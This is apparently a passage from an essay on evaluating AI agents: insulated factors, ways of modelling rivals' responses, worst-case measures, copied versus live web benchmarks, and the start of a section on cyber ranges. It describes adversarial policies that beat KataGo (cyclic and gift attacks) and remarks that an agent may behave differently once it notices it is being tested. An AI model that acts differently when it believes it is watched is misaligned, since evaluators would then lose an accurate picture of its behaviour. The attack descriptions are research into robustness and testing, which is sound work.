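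The expression do(A = a) can stand for a single act, a policy (a rule that fixes each act based on what the agent has seen so far), or a decision to deploy a certain number of copies with that policy. Adding attempts to the comparison can shrink the set of insulated factors but never enlarge it, because the condition for insulation has to hold for every pair of attempts. A claim about what the agent can do this evening only requires comparing single acts. Someone deciding whether to install it for a year needs to compare policies. A developer who releases it to thousands of firms needs to compare deployments, and can't do that by adding up tests of single acts.

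### What the speaker's purpose can decide

Many philosophers and linguists would say that the insulation condition is too rigid, because what a speaker holds fixed depends on what she wants to know. In the linguist Angelika Kratzer's standard theory of words like "can", which Santorio summarises, the word always relies on background facts supplied by the context. "She can do it" is true if she does it in at least one possible situation that fits those facts. In Schwarz's example, Jones is lost in the woods with a dead phone. He can navigate by phone in the sense that a pianist can play with no piano nearby, but not in the sense that matters for getting out. Schwarz suggests treating "can" as David Lewis treated "know", so that a claim concerns only the possibilities that speakers aren't properly ignoring, which depend partly on their conversation.

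This view yields an objection to the insulation condition in the mail example. Someone interested in unflagged mail ignores the possibility of a flag. In her context, it is true that bulk mail would work 90% of the time, and the insulation condition seems to be a rule for a different context.

The natural reply is that the purpose of the test determines which insulated facts to hold fixed. Whether to hold the mail service "up" or let it vary depends on what one wants to know, and 0.74 and 0.666 are both good answers. The same is true of the restaurant that is full on some Fridays. The flag isn't insulated, because sending bulk mail makes a flag likely. The 0.90 is correct for evenings when the service may fail but bulk mail would get past the filter. It is wrong as the chance that the agent would get the quotes if it sent bulk mail, even if one is interested only in unflagged mail. Schwarz's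 account includes a similar limit, taken from Lewis, that nobody can properly ignore the actual situation. If the filter does flag most bulk mail, a speaker can't make the flags irrelevant by not mentioning them.

The firm that may get onto its suppliers' approved lists has a good reason to hold "not flagged" fixed, but it is asking about a different setting, where the filter passes the agent's mail however the agent sends it. In that setting the absence of a flag is insulated, and the 0.90 is correct. The case is not a counterexample to the reply, as long as the firm says that it means the new setting.

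It does less well against an objection that can be drawn from *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025). The paper argues that whether a system counts as an agent is relative to a frame, which includes the choice of boundary and causal variables, and that these choices are arbitrary. Whether a fact is insulated depends on similar choices. An evaluator who compares only different wordings of an individual message may find the flag insulated, but it becomes responsive once she adds bulk mail to the list of attempts. If she treats the company's mail system as part of the agent, an outage counts as the agent's own failure rather than a fact about its surroundings. So purpose helps determine which facts are insulated, as well as which insulated facts to hold fixed, because it affects the list of attempts, the boundary of the agent and the level at which the agent acts.

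Even with that concession, the speaker doesn't get to decide everything. Once she has stated the attempts and the boundary, whether a factor changes between the attempts is a matter of fact, and an experiment can show that she is wrong. If her claim is about a deployed agent, the list of attempts isn't entirely up to her either. An agent with permission to send bulk mail may send it, so leaving that option out of the comparison gives an answer about a more restricted product. She can also choose her variables so that something about the filter stays fixed. The filter's verdict differs between bulk and individual mail, but on any one evening its rule is the same whichever kind the agent sends. She may hold the rule fixed and let the verdict follow from it, provided that she knows the rule and that the agent's mail over the following months doesn't lead anyone to change it.

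## Four ways to represent other actors' responses

When another actor would respond to the agent, an evaluator has four main ways to represent the response. She can hold the other actor's action fixed anyway. She can fix its response rule (how it would react to each thing the agent might do) and let the action follow from the rule. She can count only what the agent would achieve no matter what the other actor did. Or she can give the other actor interests of its own and let it choose or learn. These methods can give different estimates of how well the agent would do, and they can also rank two plans differently.

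Suppose a shop's agent has to collect a rival's prices by noon each day. Plan A downloads the rival's whole online catalogue. Plan B takes most prices from comparison sites and looks up only the missing ones on the rival's site. The rival can ignore or block the agent. The chances of success below are invented.

| | Rival ignores the agent | Rival blocks the agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Plan A** | 0.9 | 0.2 |
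| **Plan B** | 0.6 | 0.5 |

### Freezing the action or fixing the rule

An evaluator who fixes the rival's action at "ignore" finds that plan A is best, at 0.9. She needs almost no data, because she can test the agent on a copy of the rival's site with its defences switched off. But if the rival treats the two plans differently, the comparison is only a controlled direct effect. From it, the shop learns what the agent would achieve if the rival ignored it.

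To fix the response rule instead, she has to find out how often the rival blocks each plan. If it blocks A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.1, the chances of success are

- plan A: 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41
- plan B: 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.59

and B is best. These figures estimate how the agent would do against the rival as it behaves now. The data have to cover both plans but needn't be very precise. A overtakes B only if the rival blocks A less than about 44% of the time, and a few dozen trials would usually be enough to rule that out.

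A fixed rule also makes testing much simpler. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), a study of AI players of the bluffing game Liar's Poker, notes that an opponent with a fixed policy turns a multiplayer game into a single-player problem in an unchanging environment. One can then ask what the best possible policy would earn against that opponent. *AlphaExploitem* (2026), a paper on poker, calls this amount the "best-response ceiling" and divides an agent's winnings by it, which makes results against strong and weak opponents comparable. If A and B are the only plans, the ceiling is 0.9 against a rival that ignores everyone and 0.59 against a rival that follows the rule above. An agent that always chose A would reach 100% of the ceiling against the first rival and 69% against the second.

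*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that brittle agents can score well against fixed opponents by exploiting one opponent's particular flaws, while remaining easy to exploit themselves.

### Success whatever the other actor does

Alternating-time temporal logic, which computer scientists developed in the 1990s, has a stricter notion of ability for settings with several agents. The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩φ means that the group C has a strategy that brings about φ whatever everyone else does. The same strategy has to work against every response, so having a different one for each response isn't enough. Opening the safe in the previous section doesn't meet this standard because no single entry works for every code, even though each code has an entry that works.

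A strategy covers the whole course of events, including replies to what others do. Werner (2025), in *Conceptual Logical Foundations of Artificial Social Intelligence*, criticises several earlier formal accounts of ability for looking only one step ahead, an approach he considers unworkable with many agents. He distinguishes "pessimistic but safe" ability from "optimistic but unsafe" ability, and adds versions based on probability and expected utility.

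Neither of the shop's plans is certain to succeed, so this example needs a graded version of the strict notion. For each plan, the evaluator takes the lowest chance of success across the rival's possible responses. This is 0.2 for A and 0.5 for B, so the agent can guarantee at least a 0.5 chance of success by choosing B. Picking a plan at random doesn't improve the guarantee, because blocking hurts both plans. The evaluator needs a complete list of the rival's possible responses, but no data on which ones it usually chooses. If the rival could also feed false prices to suspected bots, and this cut both plans' chances of success to 0.1, the guarantee would fall to 0.1.

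Game theorists use a related measure called exploitability. It applies to games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and it relies on the idea of a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by departing alone. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) defines the exploitability of a strategy σ as

exp(σ) = max u(σ, τ) − v,

where u(σ, τ) is what the opponent wins by playing τ against σ, the maximum runs over all the opponent's strategies τ, and v is what the opponent wins in equilibrium. If the rival cared only about stopping the agent, the equilibrium would be plan B and blocking, with a success rate of 0.5. An agent committed to A can be held to 0.2, so the exploitability of A is 0.3. That of B is zero.

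In small games, researchers can compute the best opponent exactly, as *Modular Discovery* does with linear programming. In larger games, they train an opponent and measure how much it wins. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) points out that this gives only a lower bound on exploitability, because a better opponent might have won more. It therefore trains three opponents by different methods and reports the strongest one's result. *Beyond Reasoning* trained opponents against Solly, its Liar's Poker program. These opponents won about 1.0 units per round against an early version of Solly, but only about 0.25 against later versions. Solly had probably become harder to exploit, but part of the drop could be because the trained opponents missed remaining weaknesses.

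### Actors with interests of their own

A real rival has concerns besides stopping the agent. Blocking, for example, turns away some genuine customers. Suppose the rival counts this as a loss of 0.2, on a scale where the agent's certain success would be a loss of 1, and suppose it can see which plan the agent is using. Blocking A is worthwhile because it lowers the agent's chance of success by 0.7, but blocking B lowers it by only 0.1, which is less than the 0.2 loss. The rival therefore blocks A and doesn't block B, so A succeeds with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.6.

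The evaluator now has to know what the rival wants, what it loses by blocking and what it can see. In this example, a rough estimate of the loss is enough. If the loss is between 0.1 and 0.7, the rival blocks only A. Below 0.1, it would block both plans, and the agent could do no better than 0.5. Above 0.7, it would block neither, and A would again be best, at 0.9.

The rival's response also depends on what it can see. If it must decide each morning whether to block automated visitors, before it knows that day's plan, it has to rely on what it expects the agent to do. If it expects plan A with probability p, blocking lowers the agent's chance of success by 0.1 + 0.6p, which outweighs the 0.2 the rival loses by blocking only if p is more than one in six. No pair of fixed choices is stable, because the rival stops blocking if the agent always uses B, which makes A attractive, and blocks if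 the agent always uses A, which makes B attractive. In equilibrium, the agent uses A one day in six, the rival blocks on half of all days, and the agent succeeds with probability 0.55.

| Treatment of the rival | Question it answers | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze its action at "ignore" | What if the rival let the agent in? | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Fix its response rule | What if the rival goes on behaving as it does now? | 0.41 | 0.59 |
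| Require success whatever it does | What can the agent guarantee? | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Let it respond in its own interest, seeing the plan | What if the rival does what suits it best? | 0.2 | 0.6 |

### Why a response rule can stop holding

A response rule estimated from past behaviour can fail because the other actor chose that rule based on what it had seen. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues represent this kind of dependence with causal graphs that have a node for each event and a mechanism node for how that event depends on its causes. In their example, Mr Jones turns on his sprinkler to make his grass green. The sprinkler's mechanism node is his watering policy, and the grass's mechanism node is how the grass responds to water. If someone replaces his lawn with grass that needs less water, Mr Jones may water it less, so the graph has an arrow from the grass's mechanism node to the sprinkler's.

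For the price-collecting agent, the event nodes are the day's plan, the rival's response and the result. The agent's policy is the mechanism behind the plan, and the response rule is the mechanism behind the rival's response. If the rival learns what the agent is like, an arrow also runs from the agent's policy to the response rule. An evaluator who fixes the rule deletes this arrow. Her results will be right only if the rule doesn't depend on the agent's policy or changes too slowly in response to it to matter.

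MacDermott and colleagues distinguish interventions that an agent can adapt its policy to from those it can't. A rival follows its existing rule if the evaluator overrides the plan on one day, but it can adapt if she permanently changes the agent's policy.

In the version where the rival decides each morning whether to block, the agent has used B every day for months, and the rival has learned this and never blocks. The evaluator tries A one morning, sees it go through, and concludes that A succeeds with probability 0.9. The shop switches to A. A few weeks later the rival notices and starts blocking every morning, which lowers the success rate to 0.2. Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that patterns estimated under one government policy may not survive a change of policy.

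The evaluator can do better by modelling how the rival learns. For example, the rival might look back over 30 days and block if it saw A on more than five of them. She can then hold this procedure fixed and derive the rival's rule from it. Against this procedure, the agent could safely use A on five days in every 30 and succeed 65% of the time on average. But the rival might eventually notice that the agent always stops at five. Modelling each further adaptation could go on indefinitely, so an evaluator who fixes a rule or a learning procedure should say how long she expects it to last. MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring how quickly an agent adapts by modelling interventions at different timescales. An evaluator could do the same for the rival.

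### Go programs against opponents trained to beat them

Some of the clearest evidence about opponents that learn comes from the board game Go. KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, learned by playing against itself, and when it looks ahead it assumes its opponent chooses moves as it would. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) froze a copy of KataGo and trained another program, the adversary, solely to beat it. The adversary could query KataGo's neural network to predict its moves but couldn't inspect its weights. The adversary began with random play and faced progressively stronger versions of KataGo.

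An early adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, by tricking it into passing too soon, which ended the game while KataGo was behind. Training this adversary took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The experimenters then stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games. When they trained a new adversary against the defended program, it learned to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capture the ring.

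This cyclic attack worked even when KataGo searched ahead. Search is measured in "visits" per move, and at 4,096 visits KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games at that setting, and 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until just before it lost the ring.

The adversary is otherwise a weak player. A novice on the research team beat it convincingly, although *Human games*, the team's page on these matches, notes that the adversary was predicting his moves as if he were KataGo. Wang and colleagues report that a Go expert on the team learned the attack from game records and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online.

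KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original adversary then won none of 50 games against a version using 32 visits, but after further training against the updated program, it won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others, and new adversaries beat all three. Of the other two defences, one alternated between training the attacker and the defender for nine rounds, and the other replaced KataGo's usual network, which is suited to local patterns, with a vision transformer, a type of network also used to analyse images.

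| Program under attack | Adversary | Program's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained cyclic attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained cyclic attack | 512 | 81% |
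| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stops it from recapturing.

The defences made attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI, the cyclic attack's win rate against the December 2023 program fell from 65% at 4,096 visits to 27% at 65,536. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing. After nine rounds, the defended program beat all the attackers from earlier rounds, so a test using only those attackers would have made it look nearly secure. The separately trained adversary took less than 5% as much computing to train as the program it beat.

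How well a program resists attack can depend on whether the adversary was trained against it. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a later design that combines transformer layers with KataGo-style layers to help a program use information from the whole board. On 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, the design reduced the probability of a successful attack from 70.44% to 23.91%. This is an improvement against known attacks, but the games came from an adversary trained against a different program. In the experiment with the vision transformer, the original adversary won only 2.5% of games at 512 visits, while the adversary retrained against the vision transformer won 78% even at 65,536 visits.

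Even a retrained adversary may miss many of a program's flaws. A comment on *Beyond the Board* explains that rings are rare when a program plays against itself, so it gets little practice with them and keeps many separate flaws. Any one adversary probably finds one or two of these and then concentrates on them. This is another case of the lower-bound problem, because a program's losses to known adversaries may understate how badly it could lose.

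People can also study a program. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 after studying it for months, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). He had a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points, and won the deciding game by playing for territory and avoiding fights. The match had only three games and a handicap, so it is hard to tell how much his study contributed. Son quotes him in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* as saying that one unexpected move in the opening game "made all of my preparation over the past month useless". He also said that humans can't beat AI in an even game.

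Adam Gleave, one of the researchers behind the attacks, told Scientific American that he had wrestled with whether to keep calling such programs superhuman. The label is accurate for KataGo's results against strong human players who play normally, but false if it means that KataGo plays at a superhuman level no matter what its opponent does.

### Measures of power

Defining an agent's power requires similar assumptions about other people. *Robustness and Resource Control* (Levinstein and Rushing, 2023) distinguishes control over resources that matter to humanity, a position from which one could reach many different goals, and "goal robust" power, which is the ability to reach one's own goal in varying circumstances. Goal robust power comes closest to the worst-case treatment. If two people take a bus to the airport, the one with money for a taxi has more of it, because a breakdown won't ruin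 her plans. At the limit, a powerful agent gets what it wants whatever happens. Short of that limit, one has to specify which events count and how likely they are. By this standard, plan B is more robust than plan A because blocking reduces B's performance by 0.1 and A's by 0.7, but A still does better if the rival is likely enough to ignore it.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a numerical measure for a robot that is meant to empower people. If V(g) is the probability that a person would achieve the goal g when pursuing it, her power in bits is

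W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ,

where the sum runs over all her possible goals. They set ζ to 2, so that reliable success counts for more than a gamble. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has exactly one bit of power.

V(g) depends on what everyone else does, and Heitzig and Potham combine several treatments to estimate it. The robot assumes that each person has fixed beliefs about how other people behave, perhaps based on social norms, and that she expects the robot to take the worst action it hasn't publicly ruled out. It predicts what she would do given these beliefs, then uses its own estimates of other people's behaviour to work out how often she would succeed. The worst-case assumption is meant to reward the robot for making commitments, because a person who knows what the robot won't do can achieve more. Heitzig and Potham don't claim that this assumption is realistic. Fixed beliefs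 also mean that the robot doesn't have to choose between several possible equilibria.

The choice of assumptions has a large effect on the result, even when the shop has the same agent and the same two plans. We can treat the shop as a perfectly rational person whose goal is either to have the rival's prices by noon or not to have them. It can guarantee not having them by doing nothing, so its power is log₂(1 + V²), where V is its chance of getting the prices with the better plan. Its power is 0.86 bits if the rival always ignores the agent, 0.43 under the fixed response rule, 0.32 in the worst case and 0.44 if the rival sees the plan and acts in its own interest.

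### Whether worst-case tests understate capability

KataGo can obviously play Go, but it looks like a poor player on a worst-case test because it loses almost every game to an opponent that amateurs can beat. An agent that prepares for the worst also passes up easy gains. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* shows that this loss is at most the gap between what the best response would win against a particular weak opponent and what equilibrium play guarantees. Against a rival that always ignores the agent, the gap is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, but the agent actually loses only 0.3 by choosing B, because B does better than its guarantee. Shin similarly complained that KataGo is "too perfect" and doesn't take desperate risks even when it is behind.

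The objection is right that a guarantee is a bad estimate of how an agent usually performs. If nobody has a reason to oppose the agent, its results under a well-estimated response rule are a better guide. But a guarantee is the right figure when others have both a motive and the means to study the agent. Wang and colleagues note that attackers can practise on any system they can run a copy of, which includes many commercial products. The worst case is therefore more likely for a widely sold agent than for one used in a single office. A low guarantee also shouldn't reassure anyone worried about harm, because the real defenders may be slow, careless or absent.

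An evaluator who is unsure which case she is in can combine the two approaches. In a restricted Nash response, a method from poker research, the opponent follows a model of its usual behaviour with a probability p that the evaluator sets, and plays freely the rest of the time. Suppose the rival ignores the agent when following the model and does whatever hurts the agent most when playing freely. Plan A then succeeds with probability 0.2 + 0.7p and plan B with probability 0.5 + 0.1p, so A is better only if p is above 0.5. For example, A scores 0.76 and B scores 0.58 when p is 0.8, but A scores 0.41 and B scores 0.53 when p is 0.3.

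## Web agents tested on copied and live websites

Evaluators test web agents either on real websites or on copies they run themselves. A copy starts in the same state every time and has no other visitors. On a live site, other customers, staff and security systems may react to the agent, and the pages may change between tests. Testing on a copy therefore holds many factors fixed at once, including some that would have responded to the agent on a live site.

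### Sites that reset to the same state

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) is one of the most widely used sets of copied websites. It includes an online shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and an administration site for shop owners, along with a map, an encyclopedia and a few tools. The copies run on the kind of open-source software that many real sites use, and they contain data from real sites. Scripts reset everything to the same starting state, and the same action in the same state always has the same result.

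WebArena has 812 tasks. Some ask for information, such as when the user last bought shampoo, and a scoring program compares the agent's answer with a stored one. Others ask the agent to change something, and the program checks the site's pages or database for the change, so the agent can use any method that produces the right result. The best agent in 2023, which used GPT-4, completed 14.41% of the tasks, while people completed 78.24%.

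Zhou and colleagues chose copies because live sites challenge bots with CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to tell people from software) and their content and configuration change unpredictably, which makes it hard to compare agents fairly over time. A copy removes both the CAPTCHAs, which are a reaction to visitors, and the content changes, which happen whether or not the agent visits.

Copied websites also have faults. *Surfer 2* (2025), a report on a web agent, notes that one WebArena task can leave traces that affect the next. It also corrects 71 tasks with wrong labels, including one whose stored answer was 24 orders instead of 21. According to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026), a later release, WebArena-Verified, includes audited tasks and answers, and a scoring program that always gives the same result for the same run.

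### Tests on live sites

An older approach was to store snapshots of real pages. *Mind2Web* (2023) did this for 137 sites and predicted that systems trained on the snapshots would transfer readily to live sites. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) rechecked 650 of the Mind2Web tasks and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated reference solutions. They built a successor that uses live sites, Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 sites. Human reviewers scored every run, and Xue and colleagues developed a language-model judge that agreed with the reviewers about 85% of the time.

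Developers had claimed success rates near 90% on WebVoyager, an earlier live test that covers 15 sites. On Online-Mind2Web, OpenAI's Operator completed 61.3% of tasks, Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56.3%, and four other agents completed between 28% and 31%. Both tests use live sites, so the difference in success rates came mainly from the tasks and the scoring. A simple program that ran one Google search and opened a result could solve 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks, but only 22% of a sample of Online-Mind2Web tasks.

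Reported scores on Online-Mind2Web have since risen steeply. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports 92.8%. Steel.dev's *Online Mind2Web*, a vendor-run tracker, lists a score of 97.0% but notes that developers use different judges. Independent tests of older models found much lower scores. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) tested 12 models with two scaffolds (programs that connect a model to the browser), and the best combination scored 42.3%.

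Changing the scaffold alone could move a model's score by about ten points. OpenAI's o3 scored 39.0% with a scaffold called SeeAct, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 38.3% with one called Browser-Use. The project's web page, Princeton's *Online Mind2Web*, also lists o3 at 29.0% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 28.3%, apparently with the scaffolds swapped. Neither scaffold is therefore neutral for comparing the two models.

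Newer live tests are harder. *WebRetriever* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2026) has 1,550 tasks on 800 sites. The best agent tested reached the right page in 37.1% of the navigation tasks, by human scoring, but completed only 21% of the tasks that also required it to extract information. The agents used models from 2025, so these figures are weak evidence of how the latest agents would perform.

*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets 153 tasks on 144 live websites. Each task ends in an action with consequences, such as placing an order, booking an appointment or applying for a job. The benchmark's software intercepts the final request before it reaches the site, so that no real order is placed. A language model then compares the agent's run, including the intercepted request, with a human's. The best of eight models completed 33.3% of the tasks, and all eight failed the same 68.

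| Test | Setting | System | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Copies | GPT-4 agent, 2023 | 14.4% |
| WebArena-Verified | Copies | GPT-5.4 (company figure) | 67.3% |
| Online-Mind2Web | Live | Operator, 2025 | 61.3% |
| Online-Mind2Web | Live | GPT-5.4 (company figure) | 92.8% |
| WebRetriever, navigation | Live | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% |
| WebRetriever, whole task | Live | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.0% |
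| ClawBench | Live | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% |
| ClawBench | Live | GPT-5.4 | 6.5% |

GPT-5.4 did better on the live sites of Online-Mind2Web than on the copied sites of WebArena-Verified, so a live test isn't necessarily harder than a copy. But it failed nearly everything on ClawBench, which also uses live sites. The cause of the drop is unclear because the two live tests have different tasks, judges and scaffolds, and Xue and colleagues left sites with strong bot protection out of Online-Mind2Web.

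GPT-5.4 often stopped early, which explains part of the gap. It ended 85 of its 153 ClawBench runs by exiting, and it averaged 13 actions per task, compared with 42 for Qwen 3.5, which came second. These exits are partly evidence about propensity. But they can't explain the whole gap, because even if all ten of GPT-5.4's successes came from the other 68 runs, it would have succeeded on less than 15% of those.

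### Layout, stock and blocks

Site owners redesign their sites for reasons unrelated to any one agent's attempt, so an evaluator may freeze the layout, but her result then applies only to that version of the site. In *TimeWarp*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) measured how much the version matters by building an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six designs from different eras of the web, with the same tasks and data. Qwen-3 VL 8B, a small open model, completed 2.6% of tasks on the oldest design and 21.4% on the fourth when it worked from screenshots with labels marking the items it could use. When it read the page's code or a text outline instead, its scores varied by only about 8 percentage points.

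Training on one design can make an agent's scores vary more across designs. Another small model, trained only on the oldest design, scored 23.0% on that design and 9.7% on the fifth. Larger models may well vary less. Still, an evaluator with a single copy can't tell how much her agent's score depends on the design, and she would need several designs to claim a generic capability.

A copied website can still change in response to the agent. If the agent places an order in WebArena's shop, the order appears in the account, because the copy runs working shop software. The evaluator has fixed the rule for how the software responds, but the copy has no other people using it. One WebArena task is to post a question about whether one needs a car in New York, and another is to delete the reviews left by a scammer called Yoke. On the copy, nobody answers the question and Yoke never comes back. This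 matters a great deal if the goal is to find out about cars or to keep the shop free of fake reviews, but not if it is only to post or delete something.

The same goes for a site's staff. A shop's staff might agree to change an order only if the agent explains the problem well. Some evaluators simulate these people, which introduces other problems.

Stock is a mixed case. Suppose other fans will buy the last concert tickets at some moment in the next hour, with every minute equally likely. That moment doesn't depend on the agent, but whether any tickets are left when it reaches the checkout does, because it depends on how long the agent takes. Xue and colleagues found that Operator explored sites at length and took up to 44 minutes on difficult tasks. Compare two invented agents:

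- A slow agent takes 44 minutes and succeeds 90% of the time if tickets are left. Its chance of getting them is 0.9 × 16/60 = 0.24.
- A quick agent takes six minutes and succeeds 60% of the time if tickets are left. Its chance is 0.6 × 54/60 = 0.54.

A slow agent looks better on a copy of a ticket site where nothing sells out than it would on the live site. When comparing it with a faster agent, an evaluator could fix this by drawing a sell-out time for each test item in advance and using it for both. This wouldn't be enough if thousands of copies of the agent were buying tickets, because their purchases would make the tickets sell out sooner.

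Blocks on automated visitors are responsive, like those on the restaurant's booking page. Zhang and colleagues found that these blocks often caused agents to fail on ClawBench, although human annotators had completed every task in the same recording environment. Zhou and colleagues built WebArena partly to avoid such blocks, so a WebArena score measures what an agent can do on sites that don't block it.

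Choosing sites without defences has a similar effect. Xue and colleagues' results are sound for sites without strong bot protection, where agents really do go unblocked, but they aren't estimates for the web as a whole.

An evaluator might instead test on all sites and throw out the blocked runs afterwards. This looks fair, but it can reverse a comparison. Suppose two agents each make 100 attempts:

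| | Blocked | Succeeded | Success rate without blocked runs | Success rate over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent X** | 50 | 40 | 80% | 40% |
| **Agent Y** | 10 | 63 | 70% | 63% |

Excluding blocked runs repeats the mistake of freezing the spam filter in the supplier example. It is better to keep them in the total and also report how many there were. An agent that stops when a site blocks it may be doing what the site's owner wants, and the success rate alone would not show that.

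Even a test on live websites can hold a site's response fixed. On ClawBench, the site never receives the final request, so it can't decline the card or report that someone else has just taken the appointment. It also can't return an error about a missing field, which the agent might then have filled in. The score could therefore overestimate or underestimate how often users would get what they asked for.

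### An operating system that changes what agents choose

Some insulated factors, such as the operating system, strongly affect the result. Microsoft's *The hidden variables in your agent eval* (2026) describes a test that gave four models the same programming requests on Linux and on Windows. Several models used .NET, Microsoft's own programming platform, on Windows and Python or Node.js on Linux. One model switched completely from Python to .NET and produced entirely different application code. The article doesn't name the models or give the number of runs, so the size of the effect is unclear. It does say that a specific enough request overrides the operating system's influence.

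An agent's choice of platform reflects a propensity, but the operating system can also affect how well the agent does the work. According to Microsoft, models write better commands and recover from errors more reliably on the Linux and macOS command line than in PowerShell, the Windows equivalent. Comparing two agents on Linux is fair, but their ranking could be reversed on Windows.

Microsoft considers a test on only one operating system incomplete but not wrong, which seems right. Insulation lets the evaluator fix the operating system, but she still has to choose which one. For a claim about a specific deployment, it should be the one the users have. If only half of them use Windows, she needs to test on Windows and on what the others use. Microsoft also recommends publishing the operating system and all software versions alongside every score.

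Factors that nobody thought of as part of the test can also affect the result. In another test, Microsoft checked whether agents would choose Azure, its cloud service, when the request didn't name a provider. The test ran under the username "azureuser", which appeared in every file path, and the agent picked Azure. The testers couldn't tell whether it would have picked Azure without that username.

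### A software company on one emulated cloud

A proposed benchmark would measure how well someone with no technical background could build a software company with an agent's help. The product would usually run on a commercial cloud service, but evaluators don't want test companies appearing on the real internet, so they would like to give the agent a fake provider. The agent might choose any of dozens of real providers, and emulating them all would take a huge amount of work. The practical solution is to fix the provider by emulating one and steering the agent towards it.

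Steering an agent to a particular provider differs from freezing a web page, because the agent would normally choose the provider itself. The choice is part of its attempt, not a background condition, so steering excludes some of the attempts it would otherwise make. Suppose an agent left to itself would choose provider A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and would succeed with probability 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 respectively. Its overall chance of success is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.64. A test that steered it to A would give 0.8, and one that steered it to C would give 0.3. Each figure is correct for that provider, but a founder who leaves the choice to the agent has a 0.64 chance of success.

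The emulated provider would also have to respond as the real one does. The evaluators could copy its price list, because one small customer doesn't affect a provider's prices. But a real provider might suspend an account after an unusual burst of activity or ask for proof of identity, so the emulation would need rules for when to do so. The company's customers would be even harder to emulate, because whether they sign up depends on what the agent builds.

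Steering may also reveal to the agent that it is being tested, which could change how it behaves. The compromise is still probably reasonable if the evaluators disclose the steering. They could improve on it by first recording which providers agents choose without steering, then emulating the two or three they choose most often.

### Reproducibility against realism

Copies leave things out, but they avoid some problems of testing on live sites. An agent on a live site can place real orders and send real applications. Zhang and colleagues had to exclude tasks whose effects they couldn't stop by intercepting a single request, so live tests have gaps too. *WebAnything* (2026), which describes a system for automatically rebuilding real sites as test copies, adds that it is hard to put a live site into a chosen starting state. On a copy, an evaluator can create a half-finished order to see how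 an agent handles it.

Copies also make failures easier to explain. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) points out that a failure on a live site can reflect some mix of the agent's limits, the site's restrictions and information missing from the site. On a copy with no defences, the evaluator can rule out blocking as a cause. The paper proposes testing the sites themselves by keeping the task and the data collection method fixed and varying only the merchant.

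The main argument for live tests is that a copy contains only the responses its builders thought to include. Automatic copying doesn't remove this difficulty. The system in *WebAnything* reconstructs a site from what a browser can observe, so it will tend to miss a defence that wasn't triggered during the observation. Repeating a test on such a copy gives a more precise estimate of how the agent performs without the defence, but doesn't help the evaluator learn how the agent would perform against it.

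Live results are hard to repeat, however. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that sites change their layouts, show different versions to different visitors and vary by region, and that the cost of live runs limits how many repeats they can report. Xue and colleagues promise to replace broken tasks with others of similar difficulty, as do Dong and colleagues. This keeps a benchmark usable, but scores from different years may then come from different tasks on different pages. Some of the rise from Operator's 61.3% to GPT-5.4's 92.8% could be due to such changes or different judges, although a gain of more than 30 points is probably mostly real.

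Evaluators can get some of the control that a copied site offers by running two agents on the same live sites on the same day. Both agents then face the same layout and prices, and each site can still respond to each agent. But one agent can affect the other's results, for example by buying the last item or by making the site more likely to flag the other as suspicious. Assigning each site at random to only one of the agents avoids most of this interference but requires more sites.

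## Simulated networks without defenders

Just as tests on copied websites mainly leave out other customers, tests of whether an AI agent could take over a company's computer network usually leave out the company's security staff, whose job is to detect and remove intruders. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that often tests new models before their release, runs such network tests on simulated networks called cyber ranges.

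### The Last Ones

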